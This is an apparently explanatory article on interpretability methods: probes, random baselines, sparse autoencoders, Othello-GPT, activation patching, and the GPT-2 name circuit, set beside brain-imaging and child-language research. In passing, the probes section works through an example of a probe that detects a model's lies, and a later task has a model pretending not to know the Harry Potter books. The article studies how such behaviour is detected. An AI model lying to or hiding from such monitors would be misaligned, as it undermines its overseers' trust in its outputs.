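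OpenAI hid o1's reasoning but disclosed how many tokens it contained, and these counts can be used much like response times in people. The model used far more tokens for ROT12, the rarer cipher, than for ROT13, even where its accuracy was nearly the same. It scored 100% when forming acronyms from first letters and 99.9% when using second letters, but the second-letter task, which is rarer, again took far more tokens. We can't tell from the counts whether o1 used a longer method for the rarer tasks or the same method with more checking.

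*Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (Musawi and Lu, 2025) tested several models on encoding and decoding Caesar ciphers. When GPT-4o could answer in any format, it got 82% of ordinary English texts right at a shift of 3, 40% at a shift of 6 and 34% at a shift of 9. With nonsense words the figures were 16%, 20% and 18%, so the common shift of 3 no longer had an advantage. Musawi and Lu suspect that GPT-4o had memorised the coded forms of familiar words. A memorised table of letter substitutions would have helped with nonsense words too, so the result favours their explanation, though each figure rests on only 50 queries. GPT-4o could also write programs for the task, and these gave the right answer every time Musawi and Lu ran them.

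They also tried QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, which encoded 20% of English texts correctly at a shift of 3 and 8% at shifts of 6 and 9. When it decoded nonsense words, it often rejected the result in its written reasoning for not being English and continued until it reached the token limit. McCoy and colleagues had suggested that o1 might similarly favour probable answers when choosing between lines of reasoning.

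*Strategy-Induct* (2026), a study of automatically generated prompts, found that its method helped most on the less common shifts. It suggests that the prompts may have taught models to handle the jump from Z back to A. The reasoning models it tested included o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, both from around early 2025. Neither study tested the strongest models of 2026, so it is unclear how far the effect persists in them.

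### Tracing answers to the training text

Task frequency is a crude summary of a model's training text. Researchers who have that text can look for the documents that contributed to a particular answer.

The simplest method is to search for verbatim overlap. In 2022 Google researchers tested Minerva, a language model they had trained further on technical text. They took 100 competition mathematics problems that it solved especially reliably and found no trace of them in the training data. They also changed the wording and the numbers of some problems, and the model did no worse. It therefore probably did not solve them by recalling those exact problems.

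A search of the training text can mislead. It misses paraphrases and translations, so a model may have memorised a solution that the search doesn't find. A model that correctly answers 412 × 7 may have computed the product even if "412 × 7 = 2,884" occurs in the training text.

*Influence functions* estimate instead how much a training document contributed to an answer. They ask how the probability of the answer would change if the document had counted slightly more in training:

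influence ≈ (effect of the weights on the answer) × (how easily the weights move) × (the document's pull on the weights)

A toy model that predicts the average of its training examples shows how the estimate works. With the examples 2, 4 and 9, it predicts 5. Giving the 9 slightly more weight raises the prediction. The estimate assumes that the prediction would change at the same rate if the 9 were removed, which gives a drop of 1.33. Removing the 9 actually lowers the prediction by 2, to 3. With thousands of examples the error would be tiny, but in a large network the estimate relies on other approximations too.

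In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Laura Ruis and colleagues applied the method to two language models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. They ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on each model's answers to 40 factual questions and 40 mathematical ones. The mathematical questions involved doing simple arithmetic, finding the slope of a line or solving a linear equation, and the models wrote out their reasoning.

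The answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of factual questions with the smaller model and 37% with the larger. For mathematical questions, the figures were about 7% and zero. Individual documents also had less influence on the mathematical answers, after adjusting for the amount of information in each answer.

Different factual questions mostly had different influential documents, but a document that influenced one slope question tended to have a similar influence on slope questions with different numbers. Many of the top documents explained the procedure in formulas or code. We would expect this pattern if the models had learned a method from many examples rather than looked up each result, although the similar wording of the questions might explain part of the correlation.

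The 5 million documents were only a small sample of the pretraining text. Ruis and colleagues note that this matters most for factual questions, because their answers depend on a few specific documents that the sample may not contain. The estimates are also uncertain. In 2020 Samyadeep Basu and colleagues found that influence functions could be quite inaccurate for deep networks, and it is usually too expensive to check a document's influence by retraining a large model without it. Even a perfect estimate would show only where a method came from, not how the network carries it out. For example, a network trained on documents that explain slopes could learn the formula or an approximation that works for small numbers.

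### The same picture from two searches

The way training searches for a solution can also affect the mechanism. For example, Akarsh Kumar and colleagues studied small networks that draw pictures in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025). Each network takes a point's coordinates and outputs its colour, so running it on every point produces a picture. Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose pictures they liked and a program produced random variations on them. After many rounds, one network drew a skull.

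Kumar and colleagues trained another network with the same architecture to draw the same skull in the ordinary way, by making small adjustments to its weights. The two pictures were practically identical. To compare the networks' internals, they drew each node's output as a picture and varied one weight at a time. In the Picbreeder network, the nodes divided the skull into sensible parts, and changing a single weight could open the mouth or close one eye. In the trained network, most nodes showed irregular patches, and changing a weight distorted the skull in ways with no obvious meaning.

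They call the trained network's organisation a *fractured entangled representation*. It is fractured because the network builds one thing, such as the symmetry of a face, out of separate, redundant pieces. It is entangled because parts that should be independent affect each other. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025), a theoretical paper, describes such networks as looking the same to an observer but responding differently to interventions.

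They hypothesise that conventional training tends to produce this kind of organisation, and that it may harm large models' ability to generalise, be creative and keep learning. GPT-4's results on shift ciphers would fit this hypothesis if the model had a separate method for each common shift instead of one rule for all shifts. But a shortage of training examples for the rare shifts would explain the results equally well.

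The skull experiment doesn't establish the hypothesis for large models. A network that only has to draw one skull gains nothing by treating the mouth as a separate part, whereas a language model is trained on text that mentions the same things in many contexts and may benefit from reusing a single representation. The two searches also differed in several ways, and the experiment doesn't show which ones mattered. Picbreeder's networks started small and grew, people selected them, and nobody had set the skull as a target.

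### What children hear

Linguists have long used a learner's input to infer the learner's internal structure. Their best-known argument, associated with Noam Chomsky, concerns questions such as "Is the boy who is sleeping dreaming?" A child could form this from "The boy who is sleeping is dreaming" by moving the "is" of the main clause to the front. A simpler rule would move the first "is", which gives the ungrammatical "Is the boy who sleeping is dreaming?" Both rules work for short sentences like "The boy is dreaming", and these make up most of what children hear.

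In 1987 Stephen Crain and Mineharu Nakayama prompted children aged three to five to ask such questions. The children made various mistakes, but never the one that the simpler rule would produce. If what they had heard fitted both rules, something in the children must have favoured the correct one. This could be innate knowledge of grammar, a more general preference for grouping things into units, or an understanding of what the speaker means.

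The argument depends on what children hear. In 2002 Geoffrey Pullum and Barbara Scholz pointed out that linguists had mostly assumed the decisive sentences were missing, and found examples in newspapers and other texts. Julie Anne Legate and Charles Yang replied that such sentences were too rare in speech to children to explain why children master the rule so early.

Language models offer another way to test the claim, because nobody builds a grammar into them. If a model learned the correct rule from the input a child gets, that input would be enough for at least one learner without innate grammar. Ordinary models can't provide this evidence because they train on trillions of words, while a child hears fewer than 100 million by about age 13. The BabyLM Challenge, a research competition, has therefore limited entrants' training data to 10 million or 100 million words since 2023.

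In 2023, Aditya Yedetore, McCoy and colleagues tested the question rule by training LSTMs and transformers on transcripts of speech to children, totaling fewer than ten million words. The networks predicted the transcripts well, but the questions they formed fitted the simpler, incorrect rule better. This supports the view that children bring something to the task that these networks lack. It doesn't show that grammar is what the networks lack, because children also see what people are talking about and have their own reasons for asking questions.

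A network without a built-in grammar can still learn some languages more easily than others. In 2024 Julie Kallini and colleagues trained small GPT-2 models on 100 million words of English and on altered versions that no human community could plausibly speak, such as one with the words of each sentence shuffled. The models learned ordinary English more efficiently. If a transformer learned a language from the input a child receives, its success might therefore depend on its own learning biases, and researchers would still have to find out whether children share them.

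## Recording internal states: probes and brain imaging

A learner's input limits what it could have learned, but researchers need a record of its internal states to find out what it did learn. They then have to work out what the numbers in that record represent, whether it comes from a language model or a brain scanner.

### Linear probes

Li and colleagues used probes to read the arrangements of shuffled objects from their models' activations. The simplest kind of probe is linear. It multiplies each activation at some point in the network by a weight, adds up the results, and turns the sum *s* into a probability. A probe for whether the subject of a sentence is plural would compute

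s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b
probability of "plural" = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s))

The *x* values are the network's activations, while the weights *w* and the constant *b* belong to the probe. Researchers run the network on labelled sentences, keep its weights fixed, and adjust *w* and *b* until the probe's probabilities fit the labels. They then test the probe on new sentences.

Suppose a layer has only two activations, and the trained probe has weights of 2 and −2 and a constant of 0.

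| Subject | x₁ | x₂ | s | Probability of "plural" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the dog | 1 | 2 | −2 | 12% |
| the king | 4 | 5 | −2 | 12% |
| the dogs | 2 | 1 | 2 | 88% |
| the kings | 5 | 4 | 2 | 88% |

On a graph of x₁ against x₂, the line x₁ = x₂ separates the singulars from the plurals, but no cut-off on x₁ or x₂ alone does.

Real layers have hundreds or thousands of activations. One version of Google's BERT, an older language model, has 768 per token. With that many activations and only 300 training sentences, a linear probe can nearly always fit any labels, even coin tosses. A good fit to the training sentences is therefore almost worthless as evidence, so a probe should be judged by its accuracy on new sentences.

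### Information that a network holds but does not use

A probe that works on new sentences shows that the activations contain the information, but the network may not use it. If the next layer in the toy example receives only the sum x₁ + x₂, it gets 3 for both "the dog" and "the dogs", and 9 for both "the king" and "the kings". The probe separates singular from plural perfectly, but nothing the network does afterwards can depend on the difference. In 2021, Abhilasha Ravichander and colleagues trained real networks on tasks for which certain properties of a sentence, such as the tense of its verb, did not help, and found that probes could still read those properties.

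A probe may also learn the task itself rather than reveal what the model has learned. To identify parts of speech, it could memorise a list in which "dog" is a noun and "the" is an article, using any activations that distinguish one word from another. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed *control tasks* to measure this. They gave each word a random label, the same one wherever the word occurred, and trained a probe to predict it. No language model could have learned these labels beforehand, so success on them reflects the probe's own ability to memorise. On ELMo, a language model built from LSTMs, a linear probe got about 97% of parts of speech right and about 71% of random labels. A probe with a hidden layer did about as well on parts of speech but got about 93% of random labels right, so its high score on parts of speech is weak evidence of how ELMo organises words.

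A third possibility is that the information was already in the input and the network just passed it along. Researchers can check this by probing an untrained network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues for doing this routinely, and takes its title from a brain-imaging experiment. In 2009 Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A type of analysis common at the time found places in the salmon's brain whose signal matched the task. This type of analysis tests thousands of points separately. If it tests 8,000 points at a threshold that pure noise passes once in a thousand tries, about eight points will seem active by chance. Correcting for the number of tests removes them.

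The counterpart for language models was a copy of BERT with random weights. Some of its activations on 300 sentences from film reviews correlated with whether the review was favourable. A correction should remove those correlations too. But a probe trained on the same activations also did better than chance on sentences it had not seen, because even a random network gives each word its own vector. A word like "awful" therefore shifts a sentence's average activations fairly consistently, and a probe can learn to detect the shift. The information about sentiment comes from the words and the probe's training labels, since the network was never trained on anything.

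*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore compares each trained network with 100 random versions of itself. If *k* of *B* random networks score at least as well as the trained one, the probability of so good a result by chance is at most about

p = (1 + k) ÷ (B + 1)

With 100 random networks the smallest possible value is just under 0.01, and 20 are enough to get below the customary 0.05.

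| What the probe predicted | Network | Result against the random versions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | BERT | no layer significantly better |
| Parts of speech | BERT | only the middle layers significantly better |
| Latitude and longitude of named places | Pythia-160M | final layers clearly better |

Every layer of the trained BERT had predicted sentiment much better than guessing, so the result depended on the choice of comparison. In the place-name test, the random versions kept Pythia's learned word vectors, which alone predicted location with an R² of about 0.45. Random layers reduced this to about 0.38 by the end of the network, and the trained layers did better than the random ones.

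The comparison measures what training added, not what the network uses. A network may well use part-of-speech information that is already present in the word vector, but a probe on that layer would fail the test. To isolate other factors, researchers can shuffle the labels, randomise a single layer, or use a copy from partway through training.

The paper's wider proposal is to treat any explanation of a network as a statistical estimate. Researchers would state which questions the explanation should answer, which kinds of explanation they considered, how they measured error and how uncertain the result is. They would also check whether the evidence singles out one explanation. The paper regards the failure to do so as the deeper problem, and notes that even methods that manipulate a network's internals have produced explanations of random networks. The paper points out that many of the fixes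 so far, such as comparisons with random baselines, have been statistical, in reply to the possible objection that the field needs better methods rather than statistics. The proposal exempts exploratory work, which aims to generate hypotheses.

A probe can find only what somebody has thought to label. *Sparse autoencoders*, which need no labels, are separate networks that learn a long list of directions, called features, and rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few of them. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the use of many features at once. Researchers then work out what a feature stands for from the texts that activate it. In 2024 Anthropic extracted millions of features from its model Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. When researchers amplified that feature, the model kept bringing up the bridge. But in 2025 Thomas Heap and colleagues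 found apparently meaningful features in random transformers, and Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave the method lower priority after ordinary linear probes did better at detecting harmful requests. Barez and colleagues list other problems, such as features that never activate, near-duplicates, and features that change when training starts from different random weights. Researchers still use sparse autoencoders and several successors, but a feature with a plausible label needs the same checks as a probe.

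### The board inside Othello-GPT

In the board game Othello, a player must place a disc so that it traps a line of the opponent's discs against another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. In 2023 Kenneth Li, Aspen Hopkins and colleagues published a study of Othello-GPT, an eight-layer transformer that they had trained on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was given as a list of squares, such as "C5, C6", with no board or rules. The model's top prediction for the next move was illegal about once in 10,000 predictions. The researchers also trained a version on data that excluded every game starting with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. This version still predicted legal moves almost perfectly in games with that opening, so it could not have been replaying memorised games.

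They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong. Probes with a hidden layer got as few as 1.7% wrong on the trained model, compared with about 26% on a randomly initialised one. The activations evidently encoded the board state, but apparently in a complicated form.

The complication came from the labels. Later in 2023 Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg relabelled the squares from the point of view of the player about to move, as "mine", "theirs" or "empty", and linear probes then got about 99% right. A disc is black if it is mine and black is to move, or if it is theirs and white is to move. On a plot with "mine or theirs" on one axis and "black or white to move" on the other, the black discs occupy two opposite corners of a square, and no straight line separates them from the white discs in the other two.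 So when a linear probe fails, the information may still be there in a simple form under a different description.

To test whether the model used the board, Li, Hopkins and colleagues changed its activations until the probe read one square differently, then compared the predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions contained about 2.7 errors on average without the change and 0.12 with it, counting both illegal moves predicted and legal moves omitted. The edit worked just as well for boards that no legal game could produce. Merely disrupting the network would be unlikely to produce the right moves for positions it had never encountered.

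*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an online article from 2024, argues that the model works out the board using many local rules. One such rule might mark B4 as captured when a player who holds C4 plays A4. Many of the model's neurons seemed to respond to particular patterns in particular places, whereas a person would write one procedure that searches outwards from the new disc in all eight directions, wherever it is played.

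| Finding | Claim it supports |
|---|---|
| Almost all predicted moves are legal | The model's behaviour fits the rules |
| This holds for an opening missing from training | The model has not just memorised games |
| Probes read the board from the trained model far better than from a random one | Training led the model to encode the board |
| Editing the encoded board changes the moves to match | The model uses that encoding to predict moves |
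| Many neurons follow local patterns | The model computes the board with many special rules |

The last two claims are compatible, because a patchwork of rules can produce a usable board. People who argue over whether Othello-GPT has a "world model" often use the term for different rows of this table. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) offers vocabulary for these distinctions, borrowed from the philosopher Martin Davies. A system merely *conforms* to a rule if its outputs match the rule. It has *tacit knowledge* of the rule if an internal structure corresponding to the rule causes those outputs. Davies also wanted a single structure to be responsible for all the cases a rule covers. If the local-rules account is right, Othello-GPT would have tacit knowledge of many small rules about captures and would only conform to the general one.

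### Reverse inference

Brain researchers can give people a language task and see which regions become more active. They also often reason in the opposite direction, inferring from activity in a region which mental process caused it. Poldrack (2006), in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, examined this practice, known as *reverse inference*. In one of his examples, researchers scanned rats and found more activity in the striatum, a region associated with reward, when mothers suckled their pups than when they received cocaine. The researchers concluded that suckling was more rewarding, which would follow only if nothing except reward activated the striatum.

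The strength of a reverse inference depends on how selective the region is. Poldrack used a database of 3,222 experimental comparisons to estimate this for Broca's area, a part of the left frontal lobe long associated with language.

| | Region active | Region not active | Share active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language comparisons | 166 | 703 | 19.1% |
| Other comparisons | 199 | 2,154 | 8.5% |

The likelihood ratio is 0.191 ÷ 0.085, or about 2.3. If a researcher gives language processing a 50% chance beforehand, activity in the region raises the probability to 69%. A starting probability of 20% rises to only 36%. Researchers are most tempted to use reverse inference when the starting probability is low, because they typically use it to explain activity they didn't expect.

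These figures come from a cube 20 millimetres wide, and smaller regions give stronger evidence. A cube 4 millimetres wide gave a ratio of 4.5, which would raise a 50% probability to 82%, and one 40 millimetres wide gave a ratio of 1.7. All of these are rough estimates, partly because the database sorts experiments into categories that are coarse compared with psychologists' theories of mental processes.

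Poldrack suggests using behavioural evidence to raise the starting probability. His example is a study by Joshua Greene and colleagues, who inferred from brain activity that emotion contributes to some moral judgments. They also found that people took longer to approve of acts such as pushing someone off a bridge to save several others, as if they had to overcome an emotional reaction. But a 2009 reanalysis by Jonathan McGuire and colleagues traced the difference in response times to a few of the dilemmas, so the behavioural evidence was weaker than it had seemed.

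Probes are open to the same mistake. Suppose a probe for deception responds to 90% of a model's lies and 10% of its honest answers, and 1% of the model's answers are lies. When the probe responds, the probability that the model is lying is only about 8%. That probability would be even lower if the model were writing fiction and the probe responded whenever a character lied.

### Mental images in the visual cortex

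Anderson's mimicry argument left the dispute over mental imagery open, but he accepted that scientists could settle it by finding a picture in the brain. The obvious place to look is the primary visual cortex, at the back of the brain, which is laid out like a distorted map of the retina. Things close together in view activate neurons close together, with the centre of gaze at the rear of the map and the edges of view further forward.

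*In search of occipital activation during visual mental imagery* (Kosslyn and Ochsner, 1994) describes an experiment that used this layout. Sixteen people closed their eyes, imagined a capital letter at a small or large size, and answered a question about its shape, such as whether it had any curved lines. Meanwhile, a PET scanner measured blood flow. Imagining small letters produced more activity towards the rear of the region, and imagining large ones produced more activity further forward, as seeing letters of those sizes would.

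Per Roland and Balázs Gulyás had found no such activity in their own studies. Kosslyn and Ochsner replied that those studies compared imagery to lying still with closed eyes. People who are resting may daydream in pictures, and subtracting one condition from the other would then cancel the activity. In one of the studies, participants were told to imagine blackness during the resting condition.

Activity in the visual cortex might also be a by-product that has no function in imagery, like the heat from a reading lamp. Two results count against this. Martha Farah and colleagues tested a patient before and after surgeons removed the visual area on one side of her brain, and the widest image she could form shrank by about half. In 1999, Kosslyn's group temporarily disrupted the visual area in a few volunteers by applying magnetic pulses to the back of their heads. The volunteers compared sets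 of stripes more slowly than after a sham treatment, whether they saw the stripes or imagined them. *A Systematic Review of Aphantasia* cites this as evidence that the early visual cortex plays a causal part in imagery.

Pylyshyn (2002), in *Mental imagery*, accepted that imagery involves the visual system in some sense but denied that this revealed the format of mental images. According to the picture theory, people take longer to find details in a small image because details are harder to make out on a small display. This explanation requires a larger image to cover a larger area of cortex, but the scans had shown only that it activated a different location. Farah's patient had had nearly a year after her operation to learn how the world now looked to her. She might have used that knowledge to answer how near a horse could come before it overflowed her image.

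Pylyshyn also argued that mental images don't behave like pictures on the cortex. If you memorise a square of nine letters, you can't easily read it along the diagonal from bottom left to top right, though you could with the square in front of you. An afterimage seems to grow when you look at a more distant wall, but an image you imagine against the wall does not. Blind people show nearly all the patterns of response times that picture theorists explain by an inner display. As a starting hypothesis, Pylyshyn proposed that imagining uses the same kind of representation as any other reasoning, and differs only in being about how things look. He did not really believe this, but said that nobody had yet explained clearly how the representations differ.

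His objection about size is weaker than it looks. Given the map's layout, a large letter's outline should fall further forward than a small one's, so a theory of map-like images predicted the shift. A propositional theory can accommodate the shift but gives no reason to expect it. The likelihood ratio therefore favours map-like activity during imagery. His larger point still holds, though, because neither the scans nor the magnetic pulses show that later stages of processing read distances and shapes off the map. Similarly, a probe can decode information from a network without showing that the network uses it.

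Evidence for the map-like activity has become stronger. Dijkstra (2024), in *Uncovering the Role of the Early Visual Cortex in Visual Mental Imagery*, reviews experiments that controlled what people imagined. Imagining a horizontal bow-tie shape activated the part of the map for the horizontal midline, and imagining a vertical one activated the part for the vertical midline. In other studies, researchers trained a classifier on brain activity recorded while people looked at letters, objects or stripes, then applied it to activity recorded while they imagined them. The classifier identified the imagined item better than chance, which means that seeing and imagining produced similar patterns.

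Dijkstra also explains why many studies missed this. Neurons in the early visual cortex respond to tiny parts of the visual field, so an imagined tree that shifts a little activates different neurons each time, and averaging hides the effect. Imagery may also work by suppressing irrelevant neurons, which would change the pattern of activity while the total stays level or falls. People also often imagine very little detail. When participants in one study pictured someone knocking a ball off a table, most left out basic details such as the ball's colour. She concludes that imagery can involve the early visual cortex but doesn't always.

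People with *aphantasia* cannot form visual images at will, but Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Imageless imagery in aphantasia revealed by early visual cortex decoding*, found that these people's primary visual cortex contained information about what they were trying to imagine. UNSW's announcement of the study, *Mind blindness decoded* (2025), describes any resulting images as unconscious. Scholz, Monzel and Liu (2025), in *Absence of shared representation in the visual cortex challenges unconscious imagery*, object to the word "images" because the activity lacks the resemblance to perception that normally goes with imagery. Their objection is a good one, because a decoder can succeed on any consistent difference between two patterns.

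Information in the visual cortex may still be useful to people who experience no image. *Working memory signals in early visual cortex* compared strong and weak imagers remembering a picture for a short time. Researchers could reconstruct the picture from activity in the early visual cortex equally well in both groups, and the quality of the information closely matched how precisely people remembered. If the memory depends on this activity, a person's report of having no image is a poor guide to what information the brain is using.

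It is less clear that imagery needs the early visual cortex at all, since some patients with damage there still report normal images. Dijkstra suggests that these images may lack fine detail, and that careful tests could show whether they do. If such a patient could compare imagined stripes of slightly different widths as accurately as other people, that would be evidence against Dijkstra's account.

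## Changing internal states: patching and lesions

A probe or a brain scan can show that a system holds some information. To find out whether the system uses that information, researchers have to change it and observe the effect. Millière and Buckner connect this to a common philosophical account of causation, in which one part of a system directly affects another if some change to the first would alter the second while everything else stays fixed. Neuroscientists apply the same idea when they stimulate a small area of the brain or use light to control genetically modified neurons. In a language model the change can be exact, because researchers can overwrite a single number and leave the rest of the input and the weights unchanged.

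### Activation patching on one pair of sentences

*Activation patching* means replacing an activation with its value from another input to see how the output changes. Take two unfinished sentences:

A: When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to
B: When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to

A good model continues A with "Mary" and B with "John". The sentences differ in only one word, so any difference between the two runs must start at that word.

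Suppose an investigator wants to know whether a particular *attention head* matters to the choice of name. Heads are the units that make up the attention component of a layer. They work in parallel, each with its own queries and keys. GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, has 12 layers with 12 heads each. She takes four steps, with invented scores here:

1. She runs the model on A and subtracts John's score from Mary's. The result is 3.
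2. She runs it on B, where the difference is −3, and stores the head's output at the last word.
3. She runs it on A again, but replaces the head's output at the last word with the stored one. The later layers then compute as usual from the altered vector.
4. She reads the new difference, which is 1.

The swap has moved the result a third of the way from A to B:

effect = (3 − 1) ÷ (3 − (−3)) = 1/3

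Repeating this for all 144 heads at every word shows where the information about the repeated name travels. It doesn't reveal processing that is the same in both sentences. For example, patching a head that signals that a person's name should come next has no effect, because its output is the same in both.

The direction of the copy also matters, because an investigator who copies in only one direction can miss a head that contributes to the result. In a third sentence, "Anna gave a drink to" replaces "John gave a drink to", so no name occurs twice. Suppose that two heads each signal a repeated name, and that the later layers need only one of these signals. Copying one head's output from the Anna sentence into A removes that head's signal but has no effect on the result, because the other head still signals. Copying one head's output from A into the Anna sentence adds a signal and has an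 effect. If the later layers need both signals, only the copy from the Anna sentence into A has an effect.

### Causal abstraction

Patching can also test a whole algorithm. An algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of a network if its variables can be mapped onto parts of the network so that interventions on both have matching effects. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues studied a suitable task in 2023, in which a model has to say whether a price lies within a range. One possible algorithm has a single intermediate variable, P:

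P = is the price above the lower limit?
answer = "yes" if P is true and the price is below the upper limit, otherwise "no"

Someone asks whether a $3 item costs between $5 and $10. P is false, so the answer is "no". If they then ask whether a $9 item costs between $2 and $6, P is true, but the answer is still "no" because the price is above the upper limit.

If the first question takes its value of P from the second, P is true and $3 is below $10, so the algorithm's answer should change to "yes". The investigator makes the same swap in the network by copying the activations she thinks hold P from the second question's run into the first's. If she is right, the network should now wrongly answer "yes" for the $3 item, although it originally answered "no" to both questions. If those activations held the final answer instead of P, the network would still answer "no".

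*Interchange intervention accuracy*, or IIA, is the share of such swaps after which the network's output is the one the algorithm predicts:

IIA = swaps with the predicted output ÷ all swaps

Here are four swaps with invented results:

| Question | Its own answer | Source of P | Predicted answer after the swap | Network's answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3, between $5 and $10? | no | $9, between $2 and $6? (true) | yes | yes |
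| $8, between $5 and $10? | yes | $4, between $7 and $9? (false) | no | no |
| $12, between $5 and $10? | no | $4, between $7 and $9? (false) | no | no |
| $5, between $4 and $6? | yes | $2, between $1 and $3? (true) | yes | no |

The network matches the algorithm in three cases out of four, so the IIA is 75%. But swapping an activation that the network ignores would have given 50%, because the predicted answer in the last two rows is the same as the original. An IIA score is hard to interpret without such a baseline.

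A variable is often spread over many activations that also hold other information. In the toy probe for plurals, "the dog" had activations of 1 and 2, "the kings" had 5 and 4, and the first activation minus the second showed whether the subject was plural. An investigator can swap only that difference. "The dog" keeps its sum of 3 and gets the difference of 1 from "the kings", which gives activations of 2 and 1. These are the activations for "the dogs", so the swap made the subject plural and kept the noun.

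Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed *distributed alignment search* to find such combinations. It adjusts the combination of activations being swapped so that the network gives the predicted outputs as often as possible. Researchers then have to measure the IIA on new pairs of inputs, for the same reason that they test probes on new sentences. Even if the IIA is high, another algorithm might score just as high.

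### How GPT-2 small chooses a name

In the best-known study of this kind, *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues worked out how GPT-2 small completes sentences like A, a task called indirect object identification. On 100,000 such sentences, the model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The right name's score was higher by 3.56 on average, which makes it about 35 times as probable. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of only 79.7% for the same model. Different scoring probably explains the gap, since a model can score "Mary" above "John" and still score "the" or "them" above both.

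Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output, using *path patching*, which changes what one head sends to a chosen destination while the other heads keep their original outputs. This separates a head's direct effect from its effects through other heads. A *circuit* is a subset of a network's components proposed as responsible for a behaviour. Theirs has 26 heads in seven groups, and the table describes what these do in sentence A.

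| Group | Proposed role |
|---|---|
| Previous token heads | copy information about the first "John" to the word after it |
| Duplicate token heads | at the second "John", detect that the name has occurred before |
| Induction heads | do the same using the information from the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition heads | at the end of the sentence, steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | attend to the remaining name and raise its score |
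| Negative name mover heads | lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | take over when the name movers are out of action |

For the three name movers, the evidence goes beyond patching. On average, they put 59% of their attention on the right name. The researchers also calculated what these heads would output if they attended entirely to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

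The S-inhibition heads relied mainly on position. When Wang and colleagues patched the duplicate token and induction heads with outputs from sentences where the repeated name was in a different position, this reduced the score difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. Outputs from sentences with different names in the same positions had less than 8% of that effect. The signal from the S-inhibition heads was therefore roughly "ignore the fourth word" rather than "ignore John". A probe that found the name "John" in these heads would have suggested a different mechanism.

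To test the circuit as a whole, the researchers *knocked out* all the attention heads outside it, replacing each head's output with its average on sentences with three unrelated names. They did not use zero because later components may depend on a head's usual output level, and zero gave noisy results. They did not intervene on the MLPs, although the model could not do the task without the MLPs after the first layer.

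The circuit passed the test of *faithfulness*, which requires it to perform about as well as the full model, by keeping 87% of the score difference. But a much smaller circuit with no backup or negative heads came even closer to the full model, so we can't tell from faithfulness alone which components the model uses.

They therefore added a test of *completeness*. If the circuit includes everything the model uses, then removing the same heads from the circuit and the full model should reduce their performance equally. This held when they removed random sets of heads or whole groups, and the larger circuit did clearly better than the small one in these cases. But when they searched for the sets that would make the two results differ most, they found some for which the gap was 87% of the original score difference. Both circuits failed this harder test about equally badly. A third test, *minimality*,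 checked for unnecessary heads. Every head made a difference of at least 1% in some setting.

If the model only discards repeated names, as in Grzankowski's account, it should fail when both names occur twice. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence about Mary's day between the shopping trip and John's gift. The model preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% for ordinary sentences. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the errors. This supports the claim that the model detects duplicates. But discarding repeated names does not explain why the model still preferred the right name in about three quarters of the passages.

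### Backup heads and later work

To check whether they had missed any name movers, Wang and colleagues knocked out all three at once. The score difference fell by only 5%, because eight other heads now produced most of the difference. Before the knockout, some of these heads had behaved much like name movers, while others had attended to both names equally or mainly to the wrong one.

The researchers suspected *dropout*, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages the network to develop substitutes for them. This became less likely as a general explanation in 2023, when Thomas McGrath and colleagues at Google DeepMind disabled attention layers in language models and found that later layers compensated, even in models trained without dropout. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* calls this "emergent self-repair" and adds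 that some models contain many independent groups of components that do exactly the same thing.

Despite its name, self-repair can be partly explained without a system that notices damage. In 2023, Callum McDougall and colleagues studied one of the negative name movers and found that it lowers a word's score when the word occurs earlier in the text and earlier components already predict it. If a researcher knocks out the name movers, this head has less to suppress, so it lowers the right name's score by less. The team attributed 39% of the self-repair in the name task to this mechanism.

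In 2024 Joseph Miller and colleagues showed that a circuit's faithfulness score depends heavily on details of the method, such as whether one removes heads or the connections between them, so a score of 87% partly reflects how it was measured. In the same year, Jatin Nainani and colleagues studied sentences for which the original procedure should fail, including ones that repeat both names. The model still used all the heads in the circuit, with additional connections between them. This result supports the list of components more than the three-step description of what they do.

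### Predicting wrong answers

If researchers have found a real mechanism, it should help them predict behaviour they have not yet observed. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested whether knowing an internal variable makes it easier to predict when a model will be wrong. They mainly used Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct and five tasks whose mechanisms researchers already understood at least in part:

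- the name task
- the price task, called PriceTag
- RAVEL, in which the model names the country a city is in
- MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects
- UnlearnHP, in which the model has to pretend that it doesn't know the Harry Potter books

For each task, they changed the conditions in two ways that should not affect the solution, such as using Chinese names or adding typing errors. They chose changes that made the model less accurate. For example, rewording the name task reduced the model's accuracy from 98% to 71%.

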